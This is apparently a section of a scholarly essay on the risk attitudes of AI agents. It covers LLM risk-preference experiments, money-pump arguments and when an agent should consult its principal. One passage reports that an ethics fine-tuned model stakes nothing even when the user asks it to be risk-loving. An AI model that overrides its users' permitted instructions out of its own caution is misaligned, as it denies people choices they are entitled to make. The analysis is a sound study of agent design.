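On simple gambles, some of the newest models are remarkably steady. Mikaelson and colleagues gave four of them the 20-token gamble and varied its wording in 68 ways. Some versions rephrased the odds, while others added a sentence, such as one saying that a financial adviser would review the answer. They also changed the order of the options and the format of the reply. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, none of the reported shifts in the certainty equivalent reached 0.2 tokens. For Claude Opus 5, the largest was about 1.5 tokens, between seeing the sure amounts together and seeing them separately. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable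 model, but on its own measure a larger number means less stability.)

They suspect that the steady models simply calculate expected value. Earlier OpenAI models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. But models can also be steady when they depart from expected value. They were cautious in scenarios where a low result had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, and rewording these scenarios moved their certainty equivalents by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. Where the models were equally cautious but no consequence was stated, the shift was 0.15 to 0.24. They tentatively suggest that a model is steady when the situation clearly calls for one policy. If so, a set of attitudes with no tie-break is a poor instruction for a language model, because the model has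 to choose among the attitudes afresh each time.

A model whose risk attitude stays the same when someone rewords a question may still change it when the stakes change. Mikaelson and colleagues also tested gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million, each paying either half or one and a half times that value. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but valued the $10 million gamble at about 8% less than its expected value. Claude Sonnet 5's discount grew from 10% to 24%. If value is linear in dollars, Sonnet's k rose from about 1.3 to 1.9, enough to move the rescue agent from Risky to Safe. Diminishing marginal utility could explain part of the change.

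The models' risk attitudes can also depend on who benefits. Kimi K3 valued the token gamble at 9.60 when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person, while GPT-5.6 Sol valued it at 9.50 for both. Five of the nine models made some such distinction. The researchers told the models to estimate what the person would want, so the extra caution may reflect a belief that people are cautious rather than a principle like Buchak's.

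Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of thirteen more realistic scenarios. In one, it could either make a fixed, low share of decisions without human review or gamble on a larger share. It chose the low share and explained that it shouldn't try to maximise its own autonomy. If we take that at face value, the model was rejecting the assumption that more autonomy is better. Someone who recorded the choice as a high k would mispredict what the model does with money.

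Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested whether risk attitudes stay stable across quite different tasks. Six models and 100 people steered a simulated drone, triaged patients and allocated investments. Each participant rated the danger of a situation before choosing an action, so the researchers could compare how boldly different models acted when they perceived the same level of danger. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two.

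The researchers found perfect agreement among the five models only after excluding Grok 4. With all six models, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the other tasks is only 0.33, which isn't statistically significant. Even a stable order only shows which models are more cautious than others. All five could be much bolder with a drone than with a patient and still rank in the same order.

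### Changing a model's attitude

Instructions can greatly change a model's risk attitude. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with neutral instructions, 44.6 (in the survey's "high" category) when told to be aggressive, and 15.9 (in the "low" category) when told to be cautious.

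Setting a precise attitude is harder. Wang and colleagues chose several target utility functions and found that showing models up to 40 examples of choices based on each target didn't help. Training worked much better, especially direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the target choice over the alternative. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched the various targets in 91–98% of new choices between two lotteries. With four lotteries, it matched them in 73–84%, partly because the target choices included some randomness and were harder to predict. The training used financial lotteries, and the models' attitudes to health, ethical, recreational and social risks changed much less.

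A developer might instead assign the model a role and let it infer the attitude. *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues) tests whether assigned roles and genders shift models' risk aversion as they would for people. It reports some agreement with human behaviour for DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, but also notable discrepancies. The language of the prompt can also matter. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two models' lottery choices with survey answers from several cities. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the models predicted people's answers less accurately when prompted in Chinese than in English.

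Developers can also change a model's risk attitude without meaning to. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on fewer than 200 examples meant to make it harmless, helpful and honest. They gave the original and fine-tuned models $10 each and let them stake any part of it on a bet with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it. The original model staked $5.65 on average, and the fine-tuned one $1.05. When told to be risk-loving, the original model staked $8.16 on average, and when told to be risk-averse, $1.78. The fine-tuned model staked nothing under either instruction.

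Refusing this bet can be reasonable. If value is linear in money, any agent with k above about 1.13 should stake nothing, and most of the rescue agent's set is above that value. But a user who wants a bolder model can no longer get one by asking. Mistral was an extreme case because it started with little ethical training. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that, across five models, a 10% rise in ethics scores reduced risk-taking by 2–8%.

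Among 50 models, those that invested the most in a hypothetical market fund at small stakes also tended to invest the most when the stakes were 100 times higher. This partial stability helps a developer who keeps using one version of a model, but an update could change the model's risk attitude without notice.

### Risk attitudes that nobody specified

An agent can also behave as if it had a risk attitude that isn't part of its design. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected reward but must stop when their budget runs out. Such an agent loses its future rewards if it stops early, so it becomes cautious when its budget is small and it has a long time left. Its losses also can't exceed its budget, so it becomes reckless when its budget is small and time is short. With a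 large enough budget, it is risk neutral.

In one example, the agent starts with $1 and plays for three rounds. Each round, it chooses either a silver coin, which always pays $1, or a gold coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The silver coin is better on average, but if the agent chooses gold in the first round and loses, it loses only the $1 it has. Starting with gold therefore gives it a higher expected final amount, $6.88 compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds to play, it should start with silver.

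The researchers described both games to a few language models. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet started with gold in the short game and silver in the long one. When told to answer quickly, they chose silver in the short game too. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason at length before answering, chose silver in both games. The researchers present these results as illustrations and make no statistical claims about them.

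Limiting k to between 1 and 2 does not prevent the reckless choice. Suppose the agent has $1 and one round left. If it ignores debts, it treats gold as an even chance of $11 or nothing, which is worth $5.50 at k = 1 and $2.75 at k = 2. Silver leaves it with $2. Gold is worth more under every attitude in the set, so the agent chooses it under every rule. If the agent instead counts the $9 debt that the principal has to pay after a loss, gold is worth only $1 at k = 1 and −$4 at k = 2, so the agent chooses silver under every rule. The reckless choice results from leaving out a loss that falls on someone else.

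The designer can't correct this by penalizing the loss more heavily, because the agent still counts only the part its budget covers. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that she can instead increase the reward for a safer action's outcomes, provided those outcomes don't overlap with the risky action's.

### Testing for a set of attitudes

None of these experiments trained a model to hold a set of risk attitudes, and most of their measurements couldn't have detected one. For example, an agent with a set and a security tie-break can have the same certainty equivalents as an agent with k = 2.

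Measuring how often a model gambles as the sure amount changes would help show which rule it follows. Suppose an agent has every attitude from k = 1 to k = 2 and breaks ties with a fair coin. Given a choice between a sure amount and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, it would always gamble if the sure amount was below 5 tokens, gamble half the time if it was between 5 and 10, and never gamble if it was above 10. An agent with one attitude and some random error would gamble steadily less often as the sure amount rose. Mikaelson and colleagues found that most models switch abruptly from gambling to taking the sure amount, which fits either a single attitude or a set with a fixed tie-break. Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek switched gradually in several scenarios, but that alone doesn't show whether they have a set of attitudes or one attitude with random error.

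A tester could learn more about the rule from menus of three plans. If the tester repeatedly offered Safe, Middle and Risky, an agent that followed E-admissibility would never choose Middle, and one that followed minimax regret always would. An agent that followed maximality and broke ties at random would choose it about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues' models matched their targets less well with four options than with two, so the tester would also have to check that a model choosing Middle wasn't making a mistake.

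## Whether the agent can be exploited through a series of choices

A company that publishes its planner's decision rule makes the planner easier to predict but also easier to exploit. Someone who knows the rule may be able to offer the planner a series of swaps, each allowed by the rule, that together leave it worse off for certain. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent with a set of risk attitudes is vulnerable for two reasons. First, when it doesn't rank two options, it can swap either for the other. It can avoid this by acting on a single attitude. Second, risk aversion makes it vulnerable, and acting on a single attitude protects against this only if that attitude is risk-neutral.

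### From a sure 10 to a sure 9

Suppose the rescue agent is preparing to save 10 people with Safe but can switch to Risky. The two plans are unranked, so maximality and E-admissibility both permit the switch. Safe's boat then leaves, and a smaller boat arrives that can save 9 people for certain. Risky is worth between 7 and 14, so it is also unranked against a sure 9, and both rules permit the agent to switch again. It then saves 9 people when it could have saved 10, which is worse under every attitude.

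No single attitude supports both switches. Switching from Safe to Risky makes sense only if k is below about 1.485, and switching from Risky to a sure 9 only if k is above about 1.64. If the set represents ignorance of one principal's attitude, the agent has made a pair of switches that the principal would not have made, whatever her attitude.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defends expected utility theory by arguing that agents who violate its axioms are open to money pumps. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if the agent's preferences require every step. The switches from 10 to 9 are non-forcing, because the agent could have stopped at Safe or at Risky. Gustafsson thinks non-forcing pumps are implausible as exploitation schemes, since the exploiter may end up just trading one thing for another.

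Whether the agent can be exploited depends on what the exploiter offers. Suppose an agent values money linearly and holds a sure $10, and a trader offers to swap it for an even chance of $20.20 or nothing. The gamble is worth $10.10 under the risk-neutral attitude and $5.05 under the most cautious one, so both rules permit the swap. Both rules then permit the agent to trade the gamble for a sure $5.10. If it does, the trader has made $4.90. If it keeps the gamble, the trader has lost only 10 cents on average. If the agent settles unranked choices with a coin toss, the trader makes about $2.40 on average each time it accepts the gamble.

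The width of the set limits how much the agent can lose in one such pair of swaps. When k ranges from 1 to 2, the agent can lose nearly half of what it holds. If the principal's answers have narrowed k to between 1.263 and 1.678, the agent can lose about a quarter. But the trader can repeat the swaps with a smaller gamble.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to. The paper proves that an agent with unranked options can be unexploitable even if it takes each choice as it comes, as long as its preferences contain no cycles. Unanimity over a set of risk functions never produces a cycle, so the rescue agent is unexploitable when it makes its switches, but it isn't opportunistic.

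### How caution alone can cost money

Now take an agent with one fixed attitude, k = 2, that again values money linearly. It owns a gamble called Jackpot, which depends on a ticket numbered from 1 to 100. Tickets 1 to 10 pay $15, ticket 11 pays nothing, and tickets 12 to 100 pay $10. The chance of at least $10 is 99% and the chance of $15 is 10%, so Jackpot is worth

10 × 0.99² + 5 × 0.1² = 9.851

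The agent therefore pays 10 cents to exchange Jackpot for a sure $10, which leaves it with $9.90.

Someone now looks at the ticket. If it is numbered 12 or above, the agent keeps its $10. If it is between 1 and 11, the trader offers to exchange the sure $10 for whatever the ticket pays. The ticket now gives a 10/11 chance of $15, which the agent values at about $12.40, so it accepts. Whichever ticket it holds, the agent ends up with 10 cents less than Jackpot would have paid.

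The agent reverses its choice because learning that the ticket is one of the first eleven changes how it weighs the $15 prize. Before it learns this, a 10% chance of an extra $5 adds only 5 cents to Jackpot's value, while the 1% risk of getting nothing subtracts about 20 cents. Afterward, the chance of $15 is 91%, and the agent gives it a weight of 83%.

A risk-neutral agent never makes the first trade, because it values Jackpot at $10.40 and so won't pay to swap it for a sure $10. The news doesn't change this. An agent with an attitude of the form pᵏ pays the 10 cents only if k is above about 1.8, though it would pay a smaller amount if k were between about 1.52 and 1.8. After the news, any agent with k below about 4.25 prefers the 10/11 chance of $15 to the sure $10. The rescue agent's attitudes therefore differ on whether to buy the sure $10 but all support swapping it back.

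If the agent takes each choice as it comes, the rules for a set of attitudes leave it in these positions:

| Rule | Sure 10 to Risky to sure 9 | Jackpot to sure $10 and back |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality or E-admissibility | may lose | may lose |
| Most-cautious or worst-case | doesn't lose | must lose |
| Equal average of k = 1 and k = 2 | doesn't lose | doesn't lose |
| Risk neutrality | doesn't lose | doesn't lose |

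An agent using the equal average avoids exploitation here only because of the particular prizes. It values Jackpot at about $10.13. If the top prize were $12 instead of $15, it would value Jackpot at $9.96 and pay up to 4 cents to swap it for a sure $10. After the news, it would value the 10/11 chance of $12 at about $10.41 and swap back. Gustafsson's argument implies that any agent that departs from expected utility, even through mild caution, is open to some money pump like this.

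Extreme caution can cost the agent even more money. An agent with one of Easwaran's infinitely cautious attitudes prefers whichever gamble has the better worst outcome. Suppose it will get $10 unless a one-in-a-billion accident reduces this to $8.99. It would pay $1 to remove the risk, because a sure $9 is better than a possible $8.99. Gustafsson treats such cases as almost money pumps, since the agent pays a fixed amount for a change that is almost certain to make no difference.

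### Planning ahead

The losses so far depend on the agent choosing without thinking about what comes next, which decision theorists call myopic choice. With naive choice, the agent compares whole plans and starts on the best one without asking whether it will follow through. Naive choice doesn't help with Jackpot. At k = 2, the best plan is to pay the 10 cents and keep the sure $10. The agent starts on this plan but abandons it when the news arrives.

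An agent that uses sophisticated choice predicts its later choices by reasoning backwards from the last one (backward induction), and takes them into account now. It sees that if it paid 10 cents for the sure $10, it would later swap the $10 back for Jackpot and end up with Jackpot minus 10 cents. So it keeps Jackpot and loses nothing.

The trader can get around this by changing the order. In a version of what Gustafsson calls the Independence Money Pump, the agent starts with the sure $10. It knows that if the ticket turns out to be one of the first eleven, the trader will offer to exchange the $10 for whatever the ticket pays, and that it would accept. Keeping the $10 for now therefore amounts to holding Jackpot, which the agent values at $9.85, so it will pay the trader 10 cents now not to make the offer. It ends up with $9.90, although it could have kept $10 by refusing both to pay and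 to make the exchange. A risk-neutral agent would welcome the exchange offer.

Larger losses are possible. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the trader will offer an even chance of $41 in exchange for the sure $10. At k = 2, the agent would accept the offer because it values the gamble at $10.25. Before the toss, however, the agent faces a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $41, which it values at about $7.56. It would therefore pay up to $2.44 to prevent the offer, even though it would accept the offer if the trader made it.

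Buchak has argued that an agent with a cautious risk function can be rational over time, either by planning ahead in this way or by sticking to its plans. Briggs replies that planning ahead doesn't work, and the payment to the trader seems to support Briggs. One could answer that the agent can't make its later self refuse the gamble, so the plan of keeping the $10 isn't available at the start. The 10 cents then buys protection from a choice the agent would otherwise make. Gustafsson considers this defence for a different pump and replies that the payment may be sensible given the agent's preferences, but that those same preferences make the better plan unavailable. I think this reply is right as far as the principal is concerned. She has lost 10 cents because of how her agent weighs risks, even if paying was the best option the agent had.

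Planning ahead also gives mixed results when options are unranked. An agent that holds a sure 10 can see that if it trades the 10 for Risky, it might later trade Risky for 9. Gustafsson argues that it should keep the 10, because if it ended up with 9, it would have reason to regret giving up the 10 but not to regret giving up Risky, which it never preferred to 9. He also holds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will do later, so taking Risky is a mistake even if the agent would then have kept it.

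This kind of precaution prevents the loss, but Gustafsson shows that it creates a forcing pump. Suppose the agent has a sure 10 and knows that it will get the following offers, one after another, until it accepts one:

1. Save 9 people for certain.
2. Save 8 people for certain.
3. Carry out Risky.
4. Carry out a worse version of Risky, with an even chance of saving 27 people or nobody.

If the agent reached the worse version of Risky, it might accept it or keep its 10, since the two are unranked. When it considers Risky itself, it therefore accepts, because refusing might lead to the worse version and can't lead to anything it prefers to Risky. When it considers the sure 8, it expects to get Risky if it refuses, but it might still accept because 8 and Risky are unranked. So when it considers the sure 9, refusing might leave it with 8 and can't lead to anything it prefers to 9. It must therefore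 accept 9, although it could have kept its 10 by refusing everything.

An agent that breaks ties by Levi's security test can lose in the same way without taking any special precautions, because its choices can form a cycle. Suppose it holds a sure 10 and will be offered a sure 9, then Bold (an even chance of saving 30 people or 1), then Steady (a 95% chance of saving 13). If it still held the 10 when offered Steady, it would accept, because Steady is better than 10 on every attitude. If it were offered Bold, it would therefore be choosing between Bold and Steady, and it would take Bold, which has the better worst outcome. So when it is offered the 9, it is choosing between the 9 and Bold, and it accepts the 9 because that has the better worst outcome. Without the tie-break, the agent could have refused the 9 and avoided the loss, but the tie-break requires it to accept.

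Operations researchers have begun to model agents that plan ahead without knowing their own later preferences. *A distributionally robust optimization framework for attribute-independent preference estimation* (Ji and Zhang, 2026) describes a decision maker that first picks a strategy, such as which supplier to use. The strategy determines how likely each option is to be available later. The decision maker then sees which options are available and takes the one it likes best. Ji and Zhang estimate those later preferences from past choices. The decision maker picks the strategy with the best worst-case result across all probability distributions close enough to that estimate, allowing for its later choice.

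Ji and Zhang's model combines the worst-case rule with planning ahead, but it isn't about risk attitudes, and it avoids both of the agent's problems. Their decision maker knows what it prefers by the time it makes its later choice, so no options are unranked. Ji and Zhang compare the earlier choice to precommitment, in which someone limits her own future options. But in their formula, making another option more likely to be available never reduces a strategy's value, so their decision maker would never pay to prevent an offer, whereas the agent with k = 2 does.

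### Sticking to a plan

A resolute agent carries out its plan even if it would now choose differently, which prevents every loss described so far. If it has decided to keep its sure $10, it never reaches the offer of $9, and if it has decided on Risky, it refuses that offer. An agent with k = 2 that starts with a sure $10 keeps it and turns down the later gamble, so it has no reason to pay the trader.

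The drawback of resoluteness is very different in the two cases. When the agent turns down 9 in favour of Risky, it acts on a preference that some of its attitudes support. But when the ticket is one of the first eleven, the 10/11 chance of $15 is worth between $12.40 and $13.64 under every permissible attitude, from k = 1 to k = 2. A principal who checked on the agent at that moment would find it keeping its $10 anyway, because of a worry about a 1% risk that no longer exists in that form.

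Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against one's own preference in this way, because the reason for adopting the plan has gone. He also considers several other accounts of resoluteness. On one, an agent that adopts a plan revises its preferences so that it wants to follow the plan. He replies that if agents have to change their preferences to avoid losing, this counts against the original preferences. On another, the agent loses the ability to depart from the plan. He replies that people can usually break their plans, and that if the agent really can bind itself, this is an additional option that the original problem didn't include.

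These replies are much less damaging to a designer than to a philosopher who wants to defend cautious preferences, because the designer wants to prevent the losses and doesn't need to show that the preferences are rational. She may be able to program an agent to lock in a choice. Gustafsson's point about additional options still matters to her, because locking in a choice may cost money. If locking in its sure $10 costs the agent 12 cents, it will pay the trader 10 cents instead.

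A locked plan also has to allow for news the designer didn't anticipate. If the helicopter breaks down, for example, a rescue agent should abandon Risky. The designer therefore has to decide which changes in circumstances release the agent from its plan, and a clever trader might be able to cause one of them. If the plan covers many small risks, the agent also loses most of its caution about each one, as Thoma argued in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*.

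### Refusing what is worse than an earlier option

Petersen proposes a less demanding rule for agents with unranked options. The agent lists the plans that are acceptable now, drops any that were worse than another plan available at an earlier point, and may choose any of the rest. For example, after switching from Safe to Risky, it can't accept a sure 9, because it could have had 10. Petersen proves that if an agent using this rule makes all its choices before any uncertainty resolves, it never ends up with something worse than another result it could have reached. The proof assumes only that the agent's preferences have no cycles, so it covers an agent with a set of risk functions.

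The rule also prevents the agent from being exploited through Gustafsson's four offers. The agent would refuse the sure 9 and the sure 8, because it can still keep its 10, and it would refuse the worse version of Risky after turning down the better one. It therefore ends up with either Risky or a sure 10. The rule also stops the agent from settling for a smaller sure amount when a larger one is available. If the agent could swap a sure 10 for Risky and then Risky for a sure 11, it would end up with Risky or 11, never 10.

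Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind on the grounds that the past is irrelevant. Once Safe's boat has left, saving 10 people is no longer possible, and the agent should consider only what it can still do. It is hard to say what would be irrational about taking the 9 at that point. But the rule only chooses between options that the agent doesn't rank, so following it never requires the agent to act against a preference. Because it also prevents a sure loss, a designer has enough reason to adopt it.

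The rule doesn't prevent the agent from being exploited because of its own caution. After the news about the ticket, the 10/11 chance of $15 is better under every attitude in the set, so it is the only acceptable plan left and the agent swaps back. Petersen also has results for agents that receive news between choices, but assumes that the agent values each gamble at its expectation under every member of its set. An agent with k = 2 in its set doesn't do this.

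A stricter version would forbid the agent to take anything worse than what it gave up, even if every attitude now preferred it. The agent then couldn't swap its sure $10 back for Jackpot, because it would get the ticket's payout minus 10 cents, which is worse than the fee-free ticket it owned earlier. It would be stuck with $9.90 even though every attitude preferred the ticket. The stricter version also can't stop the agent from paying the trader to go away, because at that point the agent hasn't given anything up.

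A rule that depends on the past also makes the agent's later choices narrower than its set. If it has given up a sure 13 for Risky, it will now refuse any sure number below 13, although sure numbers between 7 and 13 are all unranked against Risky. Its choices look like those of an agent with a k of at most about 1.1. Petersen considers the worry that such an agent will eventually behave as if it had only one set of complete preferences, and replies that it chose its plan freely at the start, when several plans were permissible. Petersen also shows that there are limits to how far its choices can narrow when options turn up that it had never considered. One could reasonably object that a town cares about what the planner does, not what it might have done under another plan.

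The agent does surprisingly well with a simpler rule, which is to keep to its current course unless every attitude in its set favors an alternative. It never switches from Safe to Risky, so it never reaches the 9. If its set includes risk neutrality, it also never pays the 10 cents, because each change must increase expected value and so no series of changes can leave it with what it started with minus a fee. This protection disappears if the set contains only attitudes above about k = 1.8, all of which favor paying. The agent also misses gains, since it stays at 10 if the only way to reach 11 is through Risky.

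### Refusing free information

A cautious agent can harm its own prospects even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose an agent with k = 2 must choose between a sure $10 and Jackpot, and someone offers to tell it beforehand, for free, whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. Without this information, the agent takes the sure $10. With it, the agent would choose Jackpot if the ticket was one of the first eleven, and otherwise both options would pay $10. Accepting the information therefore gives the agent the same prospects as Jackpot, which it values at $9.85, so it would pay almost 15 cents not to be told.

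The agent refuses to listen because it predicts that it would act on what it heard. The information itself does no harm, since the agent could listen and still take the sure $10. A risk-neutral agent chooses Jackpot in either case and doesn't mind listening. A resolute agent can also listen safely, but it doesn't use the information.

This seems worse than losing a few cents to a trader. A medical assistant with the same attitude might turn down a free test for a patient because the result could lead it to recommend a riskier treatment. The patient could fairly complain that she wanted the result, whatever her attitude to risk.

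Troffaes reports that Teddy Seidenfeld compared the worst-case rule with E-admissibility for sets of probabilities and argued against the worst-case rule when decisions come in sequence. Suppose an agent that follows the worst-case rule owns a bet that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads, and it can exchange the bet for a sure $4 at any time. Someone tosses this coin and a second coin whose bias is completely unknown, then offers to say whether they match. Before hearing the answer, the agent values the bet at $5. After hearing it, the chance that the fair coin landed heads equals the second coin's chance of heads if the coins match, and its chance of tails if they don't. Either could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet's lowest expected value falls to zero whatever the answer is, and the agent sells it for $4. An agent that foresees this will pay up to $1 not to hear the answer.

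E-admissibility does better here because the agent may still keep its bet after hearing the answer. Also, an expected utility maximiser with any one of the probability functions in the set would have no reason to refuse free information.

The problem with the two coins doesn't arise for risk attitudes, because news about the ticket doesn't widen the set of attitudes. But the set now includes some attitudes that would lead an agent to refuse information even if it held no others. In the Jackpot case, the worst-case rule requires the agent to refuse, because under that rule the agent acts as if k were 2. E-admissibility permits the agent to refuse or to listen, because neutrality is also in the set. If every attitude in the set had a k between 1.52 and 2, E-admissibility would also require the agent to refuse.

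### How far real agents face such sequences

Gustafsson doesn't think it matters how often money pumps occur. If an agent's preferences would force it to lose in some possible situation, he considers them irrational even if the agent never faces that situation, because rationality shouldn't depend on luck. A designer has more reason to ask how likely the losses are, and some are much more likely than others.

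An agent can move from 10 to 9 without anyone exploiting it. This can happen whenever it reconsiders its plans while its options change, as a rescue planner does when boats become available or unavailable. An assistant that books travel over several days could cancel a good fare for a cheaper but unreliable connection, then cancel that for a reliable fare slightly worse than the original. An agent that chooses at random between unranked options each time it reconsiders is likely to do this eventually.

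A cautious agent is harder to exploit. A trader who sells the agent a sure $10 and then swaps it back makes 10 cents whatever the ticket is, but only if the agent doesn't plan ahead. If it does, he has to threaten it with an offer that would lose him money on average. A 10/11 chance of $15 is worth $13.64 on average, so he would lose an average of $3.64 by exchanging it for $10. A cautious agent accepts a gamble in place of a sure sum only if the gamble's average payoff is higher, so carrying out a threat of this kind always loses the trader money on average. If the agent refuses to pay him, he would do better to withdraw the offer, so the agent needs to worry only about traders who have committed themselves to making it.

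Cautious agents may more often lose money by paying to limit their own options, with no trader involved. An assistant with k = 2 might pay more for a non-refundable ticket than for a refundable one, to stop itself from switching to a riskier route after a favourable traffic report. Its user would see an odd purchase and could not easily trace it to the assistant's risk function.

The safeguards that depend on past choices also need a reliable memory. A company may run many copies of an agent, or an agent may start each session without a record of the last. One copy could then trade a sure 10 for Risky and another could trade Risky for a sure 9, without either giving up anything better than what it accepted. To apply Petersen's rule, the company would have to keep a shared record of the options its agents have turned down on each principal's behalf.

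## When to ask the person instead of deciding

The rules so far assume that the agent must choose using only what it already knows, but often it could ask its principal instead. Questions take time and attention, and the answers may be unreliable, so the agent also needs a way to tell when asking is worthwhile.

### Forms of deference

If an agent knows its principal's risk attitude, it can defer to her by acting on that attitude. If it doesn't, she can choose a risk setting before the agent starts work, or the agent can ask her when the attitudes in its permissible set lead to different choices. While it waits for an answer, it can follow a default that she can reverse, such as launching Safe's boat while keeping Risky's helicopter ready.

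Even an agent that knows a person's attitude to risk can face a choice. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a client who is cautious both about each short-term investment and about how much money she will have when she retires. Avoiding shares protects her from a bad year but means she will very likely retire with less. Her adviser has to work out which kind of caution matters more to her, or ask.

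A setting can also control when the agent asks instead of how cautious it is. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that adds study sessions to a calendar, and asks people whether they would want it to propose the next session first or add it and tell them afterwards. That question is much easier to answer than one about gambles. But the answer gives the agent no information about k, so it doesn't help when the agent can't reach the user.

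An agent that uses maximality or E-admissibility can tell when there is something to ask about, because these rules leave more than one plan open when reasonable attitudes disagree about which is best. The most-cautious rule and a representative attitude each produce a single plan, so the principal may never learn that other reasonable attitudes favour a different one. A designer who uses either of these can have the agent report the disagreement separately. For example, it could tell the town that it has chosen Safe, which saves 10 people, and that Risky is worth between 7 and 14 depending on the town's attitude to risk.

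### What an answer is worth

Suppose that asking reveals the principal's k and that the delay leads to a loss of c lives under every attitude. The agent then carries out the best plan for her, so it falls short of the best it could have done by c. If it doesn't ask, Middle is the option with the smallest maximum shortfall, which is 2 lives. An agent that follows minimax regret should therefore ask if c is less than 2.

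Now suppose the agent thinks k is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 2, and wants the highest average value. Without asking, it chooses Risky, whose average value is

28 × (0.5 − 0.25)/ln 2 ≈ 10.10

Safe is worth 10 and Middle about 9.77. If the agent asks, it carries out Risky when k is below 1.485 and Safe when k is above it. Before subtracting the delay, this is worth

28 × (0.5 − 0.357)/ln 2 + 10 × (2 − 1.485) ≈ 10.92

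The answer is therefore worth about 0.82 lives, and the agent should ask only if the delay costs less than that.

The two limits differ because minimax regret depends only on the attitudes for which a plan does worst, while the average also includes moderate attitudes, for which a wrong guess loses very little. Middle falls 2 lives short at k = 1 and k = 2, but only about 0.29 short when k is near 1.485. If k could only be 1 or 2, with equal probability, no principal would be moderate and the answer would be worth 1.5 lives.

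Whatever probabilities the agent assigns to values of k between 1 and 2, the person's answer is worth at most about 1.71 lives. Minimax regret requires the agent to ask even if 1.9 lives are lost during the delay, which no estimate of the person's risk attitude could justify. This counts against using minimax regret to decide when to ask, at least if the set of permissible attitudes represents ignorance about one person.

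As before, the agent only needs to ask whether she prefers Risky to Safe, and it may be able to use the answer more than once. If the agent expects ten such accidents and treats each one separately, the answer is worth about 8.2 lives in total, so it makes sense to ask before an emergency. If the agent evaluates independent accidents together, it may not need to ask, because with four accidents every attitude in the set favours Risky.

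### Rules that never ask

If a designer treats asking as one more option and lets the decision rule choose, several of the rules never lead the agent to ask, even if the delay is tiny.

An agent that always acts on k = 2 expects the person to answer k = 2, so it values Safe at 10 and asking at 10 − c, and it chooses Safe. An agent that acts on the midpoint of the set, k = 1.5, also sees no benefit in asking, because it expects the answer to be k = 1.5. Under the worst-case rule, the lowest value of asking is also 10 − c, so the agent again chooses Safe.

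E-admissibility is good at showing that there is something to ask about, but it forbids asking. Asking is not the best option on any attitude in the set, because whatever the principal's attitude, she would do better if the agent carried out her favourite plan without asking. Like Middle, asking is attractive only to an agent that doesn't know which attitude is the principal's. Maximality permits asking if the delay loses no more than 2 lives, but never requires it.

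| Rule | Plan if the agent doesn't ask | When the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| Most-cautious or worst-case | Safe | never |
| Midpoint of k | Safe | never |
| E-admissibility | Safe or Risky | never |
| Maximality | any of the three | may ask if c is at most 2 |
| Minimax regret | Middle | if c is below 2 |
| Highest average, with k spread evenly | Risky | if c is below about 0.82 |

A designer who wants the agent to ask can give it probabilities for k, or have it decide whether to ask before it applies the rule. A reversible default also helps. Suppose the planner launches the boat (the Safe option), then asks the person, and loses c lives only if it switches to the helicopter. For a principal with k = 2, asking is then as good as Safe. All the rules that never led the agent to ask now permit it to do so.

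The default also makes asking worthwhile even when much more would be lost by switching. If k is spread evenly, starting with Safe and asking is better than committing to Risky as long as switching loses fewer than about 2.6 lives and the agent switches only when the principal would gain more than the switch loses. But some plans have no such default, as when the boat needs the only available crew and launching it rules out the helicopter.

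### Confidence and stakes

People often act on a rough guess when little depends on it, but want to be surer when more does. Hill (2016) builds a theory of incomplete preferences on this idea in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*. In his example, someone has seen 15 draws from an urn, nine of them black. She might accept a bet that wins $15 on black and loses $10 on white, but be unable to decide if the amounts were $1.5 million and $1 million. Both bets are favourable if the chance of black is above 40%. She has some evidence that it is, but perhaps not enough to risk $1 million.

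Hill represents an agent's beliefs by nested sets of probability functions. The higher the stakes of a choice, the larger the set she uses. She prefers one option to another if it has a higher expected utility under every function in that set. Her preference is therefore indeterminate exactly when her confidence in the relevant beliefs falls short of what the stakes require. Hill doesn't commit to one measure of stakes, which could be, for example, how bad the worst possible result is or the largest difference the choice could make.

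A similar structure for risk attitudes would prevent many pointless questions. With a fixed set of risk functions, the agent can't rank a 50% chance of $28 against a sure $10, just as it can't rank Risky against Safe. Suppose instead that it considers only attitudes from k = 1.2 to k = 1.4 when a few dollars are at stake, and all those from k = 1 to k = 2 when lives are. The agent then takes the chance of $28 without asking, because that option is better on every attitude in the smaller set, but it still asks about the rescue.

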